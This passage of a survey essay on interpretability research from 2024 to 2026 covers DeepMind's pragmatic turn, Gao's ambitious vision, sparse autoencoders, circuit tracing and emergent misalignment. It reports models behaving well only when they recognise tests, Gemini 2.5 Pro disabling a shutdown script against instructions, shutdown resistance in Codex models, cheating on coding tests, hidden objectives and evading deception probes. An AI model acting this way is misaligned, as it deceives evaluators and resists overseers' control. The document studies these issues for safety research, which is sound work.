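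Apollo's other large project was Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents and blocks or redirects them when they do something undesirable. *About Apollo* says that the organisation has become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo had raised this possibility in its launch announcement three years earlier, naming interpretability tools as one thing it might sell.

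### Possible reasons for the end of the programme

No one involved has stated the reasons, so they can only be inferred. The best-supported factor is Sharkey's choice to leave. His method worked on toy models but needed to use less compute and become more robust, and he moved to Goodfire, a company whose main business is interpretability. He had led Apollo's programme, and at least one of its principal researchers continued the work with him, so Apollo would have had to rebuild the team or disband it. But this doesn't explain why he found Goodfire more attractive, and Apollo may have already decided to wind the programme down.

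A shortage of money could explain either version. Apollo had made its larger plans for interpretability depend on finding a major funder, and its 2026 update does not mention having found one. It had also admitted losing people to industry over pay. But it was hiring in late 2024 and had months of funding in reserve, so nothing suggests that it had to close a team to survive. A lack of funds is a more convincing explanation for why interpretability at Apollo didn't grow than for why it disappeared.

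Demand for evaluations probably made the choice easier. Governments and AI companies were paying Apollo to test models, while nobody could yet use APD on anything they cared about. Apollo's leaders already spent too much time on fundraising, so they would naturally have favoured work that brought in contracts. But Apollo had been doing both interpretability and evaluations for two years, and in December 2024 it planned to expand both. More demand for evaluations would not by itself have changed that plan.

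Doubts about SAEs are the weakest explanation for Apollo's move to evaluations. The interpretability team had those doubts by mid-2024 and responded by inventing a different method and seeking funding to pursue it. Sharkey and Bushnaq kept working on interpretability, which strongly suggests they had not lost faith in the field as a whole. Hobbhahn or others at Apollo may have become more sceptical than those two, perhaps because of the Local Interaction Basis results or because APD was still far from working on real models, but Apollo did not say so in its published updates.

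Apollo originally wanted interpretability because it thought capable models would learn to fool behavioural tests. In its May 2026 update, it reported that models behave better when they are reasoning about oversight, and that such reasoning can arise naturally in training. Around the end of September 2026, Hobbhahn testified to the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Apollo's original argument for looking inside models was therefore stronger than it had been when its interpretability researchers left.

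## DeepMind's turn to practical tasks from late 2025 and its critics

By late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun to detect behavioural tests, much as Apollo had feared capable models would, and Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used this as the leading example of its new research strategy. The team set out the strategy in two posts around the start of December, and Nanda presented it in a talk at about the same time. The main post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, goes further than the March decision to deprioritise SAEs by giving up near-complete reverse engineering of neural networks as the team's aim.

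### How Anthropic stopped a model from noticing tests

According to DeepMind, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, so the tests no longer showed how it would behave elsewhere. Making the tests more realistic is difficult, partly because the model can detect text written by a language model.

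Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic changed the model's activations instead. As Nanda describes it, they took the difference in activations between a prompt like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it:

$$v = x_{\text{test}} - x_{\text{real}}, \qquad x' = x - \alpha v$$

Subtracting cancels what the two prompts share, so $v$ points roughly from "real user" towards "test". The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly to steer.

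With this steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time. The steering only partly suppressed evaluation awareness, so the rate might have been higher if the model had never suspected a test. DeepMind's researchers also consider today's alignment tests highly contrived. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that the 0% rate was misleading than as an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

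Two prompts can also differ in more than one way. Suppose that $v = e + 0.3h$, where $e$ is the direction for being in a test and $h$ is an orthogonal direction for behaving well. With $\alpha = 2$, steering moves the activation by −2 along $e$ and −0.6 along $h$. The shift along $h$ might make the model misbehave whether or not it thought it was being tested. Google DeepMind raises this kind of confounder and doubts that it explains the result. But Lindsey's team also found that many steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone in the test scenarios. The model may still have recognized the tests under those vectors, or the vectors that did produce blackmail may have changed something besides that recognition.

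As in *AxBench*, SAEs did not beat the simple difference. The DeepMind researchers admit that in 2024 they would have expected SAEs to help with steering against something as abstract as evaluation awareness.

### Working back from a safety goal

The team's stated priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, to go well. Because nobody can study AGI yet, the team picks an intermediate goal that would help, which it calls a North Star. It then picks a proxy task that it can score on today's models and that should track progress toward the North Star.

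| North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|
| Future models act the same whether or not they face a test | Suppress test-aware behaviour in a current model |
| Auditors can find the hidden goals of a powerful AI system | Train a secret goal into a model and see whether researchers who don't know it can find it |
| Developers can control fine-tuning when they can't remove a misleading cue from the data | Train on data in which every example has the cue, and stop the model learning it without changing the data |

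Proxy tasks are much like the downstream tasks researchers had used to test SAEs. The team added the North Star because it thinks a downstream task can show that an insight is true without showing that it matters. It suggests that researchers ask, before starting, whether success at the task would make them believe they were closer to the goal. For instance, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

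Once researchers have a task, they should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes or reading the model's chain of thought, and invent new ones only if these fail.

Researchers can also start from curiosity, if they work in a realistic setting and for a fixed time. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and a researcher who has found no proxy task by then may extend the time once. The validation should also avoid interpretability terms. The team considers "This SAE latent represents evaluation awareness" weaker evidence than "steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail".

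The Sonnet 4.5 example supports the advice about simple methods better than the advice about choosing a task. Lindsey's team wanted to see what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment, and then saw more blackmail. It had not set out to raise a misalignment score. A related project, on what makes up a model's "Assistant" persona, went on for a month or two without a clear goal before it found anything. A two-week limit with one two-week extension would have ended it after four weeks. DeepMind's post reports all this, and argues that Lindsey's group can work under looser rules because it has unusually good research taste and is among the first to see inside new frontier models, where there is more to find by chance.

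### The team's own account of 2024

Nanda told his audience that he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. His team could improve how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but nobody knew how to tell from a smaller error what an SAE could do. Perfect reconstruction would have been extremely valuable, but it was unrealistic.

The December post says the team made significant tactical errors, and that progress would have been much faster with proxy tasks. It learned far more from the failed prediction about sparse probes on unfamiliar data, and from similarly poor results on unlearning. The pattern it draws from these is that SAEs are good at turning up things nobody was looking for, and lose to simpler tools when researchers already know the concept they want. (It mentions one counterexample, by Nguyen and colleagues, in which SAEs seemed better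 for classifying personal information, though they lost on data that was only in English.)

Some of the work in 2024 was useful, and the post doesn't claim otherwise. The later tests that produced poor results for SAEs mostly relied on the Gemma Scope collection, so the post's complaint applies more to the months spent on small gains in reconstruction than to scaling SAEs.

### From a change of tool to a change of goal

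The team changed its tool in March but still aimed to interpret the concepts in a model's activations, a goal it changed in December.

| | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the team gave up | Fundamental research on SAEs, for the moment | Near-complete reverse engineering as its aim |
| What it wanted instead | Other ways of interpreting models, and useful applications | Progress on problems that matter for AGI going well |
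| Methods that ignore activations | Not part of the harmful-intent comparison | Among the first to try |

Google DeepMind concedes that in a strictly technical sense it is giving up on complete reverse engineering. It also says that its new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, which used to mean both using a model's internals and aiming to understand the model. The team now includes work that does only one of these, such as steering a model without understanding it, or explaining its behaviour from its written reasoning alone.

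Signs of the change had appeared months earlier. In a conversation published the day after the March announcement, Nanda (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control*, recommended starting with the simplest baselines and said that prompting had solved the last two problems his team tried. His interviewer, Joshua Clymer, remarked that people in the field had once wanted the full picture of a model but now seemed to ask only whether a technique worked. By the summer, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

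Several of the reasons in the December post are unrelated to SAEs. Models now produce long chains of reasoning, call tools and act over many turns, so the algorithm to be explained is far more complicated than the one behind a single prediction. Networks also compensate when a component is removed. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later component adds 2 more whenever the first is missing. A researcher who removes the first component sees the score fall by only 1, and underestimates that component's effect.

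Larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones had left in their reconstruction error, so the error can't be only interference between concepts that the SAE already has. The team guesses that networks contain some legible structure, which explains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Interpretability had made progress on the legible structure but very little on the heuristics.

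The team judges that complete interpretability is harder than it had hoped, whatever the tool. But in the post, it says its strongest reason for the change is that the new approach seems to have more impact. Another reason it gives is that models finally show behaviour worth studying, such as scheming and evaluation awareness. The team does not rule out that ambitious work could succeed with enough time. It is also not pessimistic about AGI, because it thinks near-complete reverse engineering is unnecessary for AGI to go well.

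### What the team worked on instead

In the team's clearest example from its own work, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on a series of maths problems in a computer terminal after a warning that the machine would shut down before it had finished them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, which was also in the terminal, and sometimes did, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

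Methods that use activations take a lot of compute on a model as large as Gemini, so the researchers began by reading its reasoning. Gemini seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, and they investigated no further. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every model's behaviour.

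The team also read transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, looking for strange behaviour. It found some evaluation awareness and some apparent frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading".

Two researchers the DeepMind team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, used simple tools to study what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model with its base model token by token and found that the big differences came mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back over its work. Given the "Wait", the base model could continue quite well, which suggested that it could already backtrack but had not learned when to. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to trigger backtracking with a steering vector. The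 combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

That project explains something about how a model works, and its test does not refer to latents or reconstruction. It answers the complaint that proxy tasks leave no room for understanding, at least of this broad kind.

Probes were the most direct replacement for SAEs. In its early 2025 advertisement for applied interpretability researchers, Google DeepMind told applicants to prefer simple techniques like probing over fancy ones like SAEs. The new staff would spend about half their time on existing methods. DeepMind planned for them to help another of its teams build probes that detect people using a deployed system for cyberattacks, as one of several layers of defence. It held probes to the same standard as SAEs. If methods based on activations couldn't beat baselines such as changing the system prompt, the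 team should work on a different problem.

### Gemma Scope 2 and the word "deprioritised"

Three weeks after the December posts, the team released its largest collection of SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* covers ten models, the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer of each model has SAEs at three places, in two widths and two levels of sparsity, for a total of twelve per layer, not counting the wider sets for selected layers.

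The release also includes transcoders for every layer, crosscoders for every model size, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest. In March, the team had been about as pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders as about SAEs. McDougall and colleagues say they were responding to a surge of work that used such tools to trace multi-step behaviour through a model.

A cross-layer transcoder writes from each layer to all the later ones, so its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. To save compute, McDougall and colleagues initialized the multi-layer models from trained single-layer SAEs. Simply combining those SAEs produced latents on different layers for nearly the same concept. So they went through the layers in order and, after choosing each latent, excluded its closest match in the later SAEs.

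They also adopted several fixes for known defects, including a version of the Matryoshka loss to counter absorption and, for a few SAEs, Apollo's end-to-end fine-tuning. A stronger form of the penalty on frequent latents, which the team had described in March, eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. This shows that the penalty works as designed, but it doesn't show whether the remaining latents are more useful for probing or steering.

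The paper's main evaluations measure reconstruction, firing frequency, automated interpretability and how compactly the transcoders can represent a circuit. The December post calls reconstruction error hard to interpret. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. Their list of open problems for others includes finding downstream tasks that compare SAEs with simple baselines.

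The team kept making SAEs after it deprioritised fundamental research on them. In the announcement, it repeats that this research remains deprioritised and offers the collection as a tool for the community. In the paper, the team writes that it is interested in circuit analysis and in debugging strange behaviour, but less excited about new SAE architectures. The paper is dated September, so much of the work presumably came before the December posts, but what is known of the timing is consistent with the team having lost interest in improving SAEs while still thinking other people would use them. Google DeepMind (2025) was more enthusiastic in public, calling the release a microscope that lets researchers see what models are "thinking about".

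### The case for understanding networks completely

The best-known reply came on 5 December from Leo Gao, lead author of OpenAI's paper on SAEs for GPT-4. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI, defended the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work.

Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program with print statements. Each message gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows the programmer all at once that several assumptions were wrong. He thinks a mechanistic understanding would help most when behaviour alone can't distinguish between two hypotheses, such as when a model might be scheming.

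He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning on a new kind of model. The DeepMind team anticipates this argument in its post. If AGI arrives soon, the team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's language models. It also thinks studying today's most advanced models would prepare researchers reasonably well even if the design changes.

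The sharpest disagreement is about how to measure progress. DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work, like all other work, by how much it helps on tasks. Gao argues that ambitious work has good measures of its own. One is to write an explanation of when each feature activates, use the explanation to predict the activations, put the predictions into the model in place of the real activations, and see how much worse the model performs. This is much stricter than reconstruction error, because an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately but has incomprehensible features would fail. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures Gao can think of, so researchers have to use weaker measures for now.

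As evidence of progress, Gao cites a method for training new models with very sparse connections. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which have 64 channels each, or over 1,500 in total. In the sparse models, Gao and his colleagues explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

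Gao's group also tests its circuits more strictly. A standard test replaces everything outside the circuit with its average value and checks that the model still works. Suppose a neuron is at 1 on every prompt for the task but averages 0.01 over all the training text. Averaging over the task's prompts sets the neuron to 1, so the model still benefits from it even if the circuit leaves it out. Gao's group averages over all the training text, which sets the neuron to 0.01, so the circuit has to include the neuron if the model needs it.

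Gao admits that explaining a model built to be simple isn't quite the same as explaining an existing one. His next target is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. Even if he succeeds, that model will still be very far from the ones DeepMind's team now studies. The stricter measures also can't show how much understanding would be enough for safety.

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal was coherent, arguing that no human could hold all the detail in an AI system. Even answering one question about the system perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. The commenter considered strong but imperfect arguments more feasible, but didn't see why work that settled for them should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic. The same commenter liked most of the research Gao described and thought it more likely to apply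 to very different future systems, so the practical disagreement may be mainly about how many people should do it.

### Whether today's tasks reward shallow methods

Researchers who keep the methods that score best on current models may end up with ones that work only because those models are easy to catch. The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the combination of interpretability tools and downstream metrics "quietly broken", though its author sees the appeal.

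In a prefill attack, researchers force a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. DeepMind's team reports that such attacks were the best available way to extract secrets from models. A commenter on the DeepMind post expected them to stop working as models become more capable and learn to recognize them. A fairer test would use a model that has been taught about prefill attacks, either in its prompt or through extra training. Methods that read activations might outperform prefilling on that test.

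Nanda, who apparently wrote the reply, accepted artificial models for testing a specific prediction of this kind, but not for open-ended exploration, since researchers might only discover quirks of the artificial training. He much preferred a real model wherever one already showed the problem, as Sonnet 4.5 did with evaluation awareness. The commenter largely agreed. Their exchange makes the objection seem more like an argument for harder proxy tasks than an argument against proxy tasks.

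A more troubling objection is that a probe may become unreliable once developers train against it. If they train a model until a deception probe stops firing, the model may become honest, or it may represent deception in a form that the probe can't detect. One of Gao's supporters argued that this limits how well any pragmatic approach can work, and that deeper understanding might raise the limit because developers could find the cause of the problem and correct it. Developers should be able to slow the problem by using the probe to choose between finished models instead of training against it. Neither side claimed to have a method that would work against a determined attempt at concealment.

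### Science, engineering and giving up

Some critics objected less to proxy tasks than to the thinking behind them. One commenter, addressed by others as Richard, argued that planning around impact and a ten-year horizon steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before they came up with them. Bau (2025) replied at a NeurIPS workshop with *In Defense of Curiosity*, which recounts the history of Venetian glassmaking. He thought glassmaking went through a similar transformation in the 17th century.

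Google DeepMind accepts that some of the field should do curiosity-driven basic science, though its own members disagree about how much. It expects such work to be over-represented because researchers enjoy it. That prediction is hard to check. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers do pragmatic interpretability, but its list of names includes Lee Sharkey, whose work on parameter decomposition is among the most ambitious in the field.

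Richard also distinguished scientific work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, from engineering that makes models safer without explaining why. He thought ambitious interpretability had aimed at scientific understanding, while pragmatic interpretability aimed at engineering. He feared that pragmatic work might mostly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Another commenter, apparently Rohin Shah, answered that most progress comes from incremental work and that such work could substantially reduce the risk from AI. Richard thought that engineering helps only if people get lucky and that it can also do harm, though he did not think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence.

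*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that ambitious interpretability could conceivably guarantee that a model reports its beliefs honestly, and asks what pragmatic interpretability could offer beyond strengthening other people's existing plans. Nanda more or less accepts that role. He told his audience that interpretability would not solve safety by itself but could help other areas in many ways. If a model put a serious security flaw into monitoring code, for example, its developers would need to show rigorously whether it was malicious or merely confused before anyone would respond properly.

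## Continued work on sparse dictionaries and on their replacements, 2025 to 2026

On 27 March 2025, the day after Smith and colleagues announced that DeepMind was deprioritising SAE research, Anthropic published two long papers that relied on a close relative of SAEs. In June, OpenAI researchers reported that an SAE had helped them explain why some fine-tuned models turn malicious. The researchers who had started parameter decomposition at Apollo were trying to scale it beyond toy models. If DeepMind judged SAEs too harshly or gave up on reverse engineering too early, these projects should provide some evidence of it.

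### Tracing a computation through Claude 3.5 Haiku

An SAE gives researchers a list of concepts at one point in a model, but the list doesn't explain how the model gets from one concept to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tried to follow the steps with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which process each token separately. A CLT imitates all the MLP layers at once. Its latents at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ there and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

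$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Training brings each $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ close to the real MLP output while penalizing active latents. The team trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

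When the team replaced the small model's MLP layers with its largest CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts, which were fairly hard ones that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt the team added an error term for everything the CLT got wrong and copied the attention patterns from the original model. The patched version reproduces the original output exactly.

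The team draws its computation as an attribution graph. Each edge gives the contribution of one latent, $s$, to the input of another, $t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the first latent and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the second. Suppose a "Texas" latent has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.4 to a "say Austin" latent, and a "capital" latent has an activation of 1.5 and a connection of 0.6 to the same latent. They contribute 0.8 and 0.9, for a total of 1.7. The contributions can be added like this only because the team holds the attention patterns fixed. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the team prunes it to about a tenth of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

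The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skipped Texas. To check this in the real model, the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

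In their poetry example, the model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise until it needed a rhyme. Suppressing these latents and activating one for "green" changed the likely last word, but only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

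Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) beat ordinary transcoders trained on each layer separately, and that both did much better than the model's own neurons with the weaker activations set to zero. But these are all ways of drawing the same kind of graph. The comparison included no outside task, so it doesn't show whether a probe or a well-chosen prompt would have been more useful.

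A simpler method could probably have tested the Texas step. A researcher who already suspected it could have copied activations from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt and checked whether the answer changed, without training a transcoder. Unlike that method, the graph suggests which step to test, and in the poetry example it led the researchers to correct their own guess. That is a success, but it does not show how to monitor a model or make it safer.

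### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many failures involve attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The attribution graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. Similarly, on multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" to a latent for correct answers but doesn't show how the model determined which answer was correct. On one attempted jailbreak with scrambled capital letters, the error terms hid almost everything the researchers wanted to know.

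Feature splitting also affects CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all twelve. Larger CLTs seemed to have more specific latents. The researchers worked around this by grouping related latents by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.

A CLT's graph may also omit steps that the model takes. Suppose A at layer 1 always activates B at layer 2, which activates C at layer 3. Separate transcoders need three active latents to reproduce this. A CLT needs only one, because the latent for A can write all three outputs, and the sparsity penalty favors this. Ameisen and colleagues noticed something like this with latents for Copenhagen and Denmark, which reinforced one another across layers in the separate transcoders' graph but not in the CLT's.

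Researchers tested faithfulness by changing activations in both the patched model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the sizes of the effects could be badly wrong, particularly with larger cross-layer transcoders. These results support using the graphs to suggest experiments, but not treating them as accurate accounts of the model.

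The method spread quickly anyway. In May 2025, Anthropic announced a free library for tracing circuits in open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), and by the end of the year DeepMind was training cross-layer transcoders for others to use.

### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

In Anthropic's other test in March 2025, teams of auditors looked for the secret goal that Marks and others had trained into a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the teams used SAEs to identify the problematic behaviour, which they didn't know in advance, and to trace it to the training data.

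Finding a hidden objective is close to what safety teams had originally wanted from SAEs. The audit shows that SAEs can help with this, but it doesn't show that auditors need them, because searching the training data also worked well.

Which method is practical depends on what the auditor can access. A developer has both the activations and the training data, but somebody auditing an open-weight model often has only the activations, so SAEs might help where a data search is impossible. The two methods might also perform differently on objectives that nobody planted. Researchers who give a model a secret goal through its training data leave text that others can find, whereas a goal that emerged from reinforcement learning might leave no such text, a possibility the audit couldn't test.

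### A "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o

OpenAI's project began with a puzzling result from Jan Betley and colleagues, who had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

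To find out what the fine-tuning had changed, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained at the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They ran the original and fine-tuned chat models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and calculated how much each latent's average activation had risen:

$$\Delta_i = \overline{f_i}\,(\text{after fine-tuning}) - \overline{f_i}\,(\text{before})$$

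The researchers steered the original model with each of the 1,000 most promising latents and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction made them less misaligned.

The most powerful of the ten, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Several others responded to sarcasm or satire. According to the researchers, the model learns many characters from its original training data. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, and these characters also behave badly on other subjects.

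The toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tests, even though that model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation. The cheating model was more deceptive on other evaluations, so in this case the latent had detected a real problem.

When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect training examples, the latent's activation rose noticeably with as little as 5% incorrect data. The models began to misbehave at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues suggest using such latents as an early warning, but the models trained on 5% incorrect data had not misbehaved in the evaluation, so a developer who discarded them might be reacting to a false alarm. A useful warning also needs a threshold that separates dangerous cases from harmless ones.

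A simpler method produced much the same steering effect. Anna Soligo and colleagues computed a direction from the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers. In their smaller models, adding this direction caused misalignment, and removing it made many misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods of this kind, and that the project raised their opinion of SAEs. Their account is useful because they tried both, but it is weaker evidence than a measured comparison.

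The SAE did give them more detail. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm latent could cause factual errors. Soligo and colleagues could also find directions for particular kinds of misalignment, but only after choosing the kinds themselves.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, and the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Anybody reading that reasoning might also have guessed, without an SAE, that personas were involved. GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning in this way, so there were fewer alternatives to the SAE for that model.

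Training on about 120 examples of secure code, without using an SAE, was enough to remove almost all the misalignment a model had learned from insecure code.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit, because they already knew how the model misbehaved and could provoke it reliably. They also ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that bring out misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100 of 2.1 million. A person could plausibly read 100 latents, but would still have to recognise which ones mattered.

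### Whether SAEs are better for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (*Position*, 2025; later published at ICML 2026) argue that SAEs are less effective for acting on concepts people already know but powerful for discovering concepts they don't, which would explain both these successes and the earlier failures. In the probing and steering tests, researchers supplied a concept for the method to detect or produce, whereas in circuit tracing they wanted the method to find the concepts.

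Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, researchers know what surprise is, but they may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

Their best evidence comes from a project led by Movva on this kind of question. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe them. They compared the resulting hypotheses with ones from topic models, short word sequences, the original representations without an SAE, and prompting a language model. The SAE produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

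Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable latent might be good enough for discovery. Suppose 100 of 1,000 headlines mention a protest, and a latent activates on only 50 of those. It would miss half of them as a detector, but it may still lead a researcher to hypothesize that protests attract clicks. The researcher can then have all 1,000 headlines labelled for protests and check. This check doesn't use the latent, so the latent's misses don't affect the result.

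This fits Google DeepMind's result with the question-mark latent, and the team drew a similar lesson in December. But SAEs have sometimes outperformed other methods when the concept was known. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) tested ways to recover concepts that developers had removed from image-generating models. Each method pushed the activations equally far, along SAE directions, a difference in means, a probe's direction or random combinations of latents. The SAE methods did best for objects, copyrighted content and nudity. The difference in means did better for artistic styles, recovering the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, while the SAE methods recovered only Seurat's.

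| Task | Did researchers know the concept? | Simpler method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining which headlines get clicks | No | Prompting, topic models, word sequences | SAE better |
| Finding a hidden objective | No | Searching the training data | Both useful |
| Explaining emergent misalignment | They knew the behaviour, not the cause | Difference in means | Both could steer; SAE gave more detail |
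| Finding flaws in a labelled dataset | No | Reading texts that activate a probe | Both useful |
| Detecting harmful intent | Yes | Linear probe | Probe better |
| Preventing regular expressions | Yes | Supervised probe | SAE better |
| Recovering erased concepts in images | Yes | Difference in means, probe | SAE better, except for styles |

The distinction between known and unknown concepts is a good guide to where SAEs are worth trying, but it doesn't predict every result. When the concept is unknown, SAEs have usually been useful, though other methods often have been too. The headline study shows SAEs' clearest advantage over several alternatives, but it shares authors with the position paper, so an independent replication would help. When the concept is known, simpler methods usually work better, though there are exceptions. Peng and colleagues accept this and say they don't want to rule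 out SAEs for known concepts.

Their argument is compatible with DeepMind's practical result. It counts more against treating that result as a reason to stop using SAEs for exploration, a conclusion Smith and colleagues had not drawn.

### What Matryoshka SAEs fixed

Absorption could be a problem even for discovery, because a researcher can draw the wrong conclusion from a latent with unexplained gaps. Matryoshka SAEs reduce it by changing what each latent has to do. The SAE arranges its latents in order, and training asks for a good reconstruction from the first few, then from a larger group that includes them, and so on. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, a simple version of the loss is:

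$$L = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_1$$

The earlier example of the word "short" shows why this helps. Its activation was $s + t$, where $s$ meant "starts with S" and $t$ stood for everything else about the word. Put the "starts with S" latent in the first group and add one more latent in the second:

| What happens on "short" | Error from the first group | Error from both groups | L1 penalty |
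|---|---|---|---|
| The S latent fires, and the second latent supplies $t$ | 1 | 0 | $2\lambda$ |
| The second latent absorbs $s$ and supplies both | 2 | 0 | $1.41\lambda$ |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the error from all the latents together, which is zero with or without absorption, so training favors absorption. The Matryoshka SAE's loss also includes the error from the first group alone. The total is $1 + 2\lambda$ without absorption and $2 + 1.41\lambda$ with it, so training favors keeping the S latent active unless $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

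*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Bussmann, Nanda and two others, tested this on artificial data in which specific features always appeared with a more general one. The ordinary SAE's general latent did not activate when a specific feature was present, but the Matryoshka SAE's did. *SAEBench* had also found less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

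The protection works only if the general and specific latents are in different groups. If both are in the first group, nothing in the new loss stops one from absorbing the other. Researchers also have to choose the group sizes. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), which applies the method to representations of items a system might recommend, uses ten groups, growing from 5 latents to 50 in steps of five. There is no obvious reason for a model's concepts to divide at those points.

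Nesting also doesn't help with a concept that isn't a single direction, and it doesn't guarantee that the full set of latents captures everything in the activation.

### Decomposing weights without knowing how many parts to use

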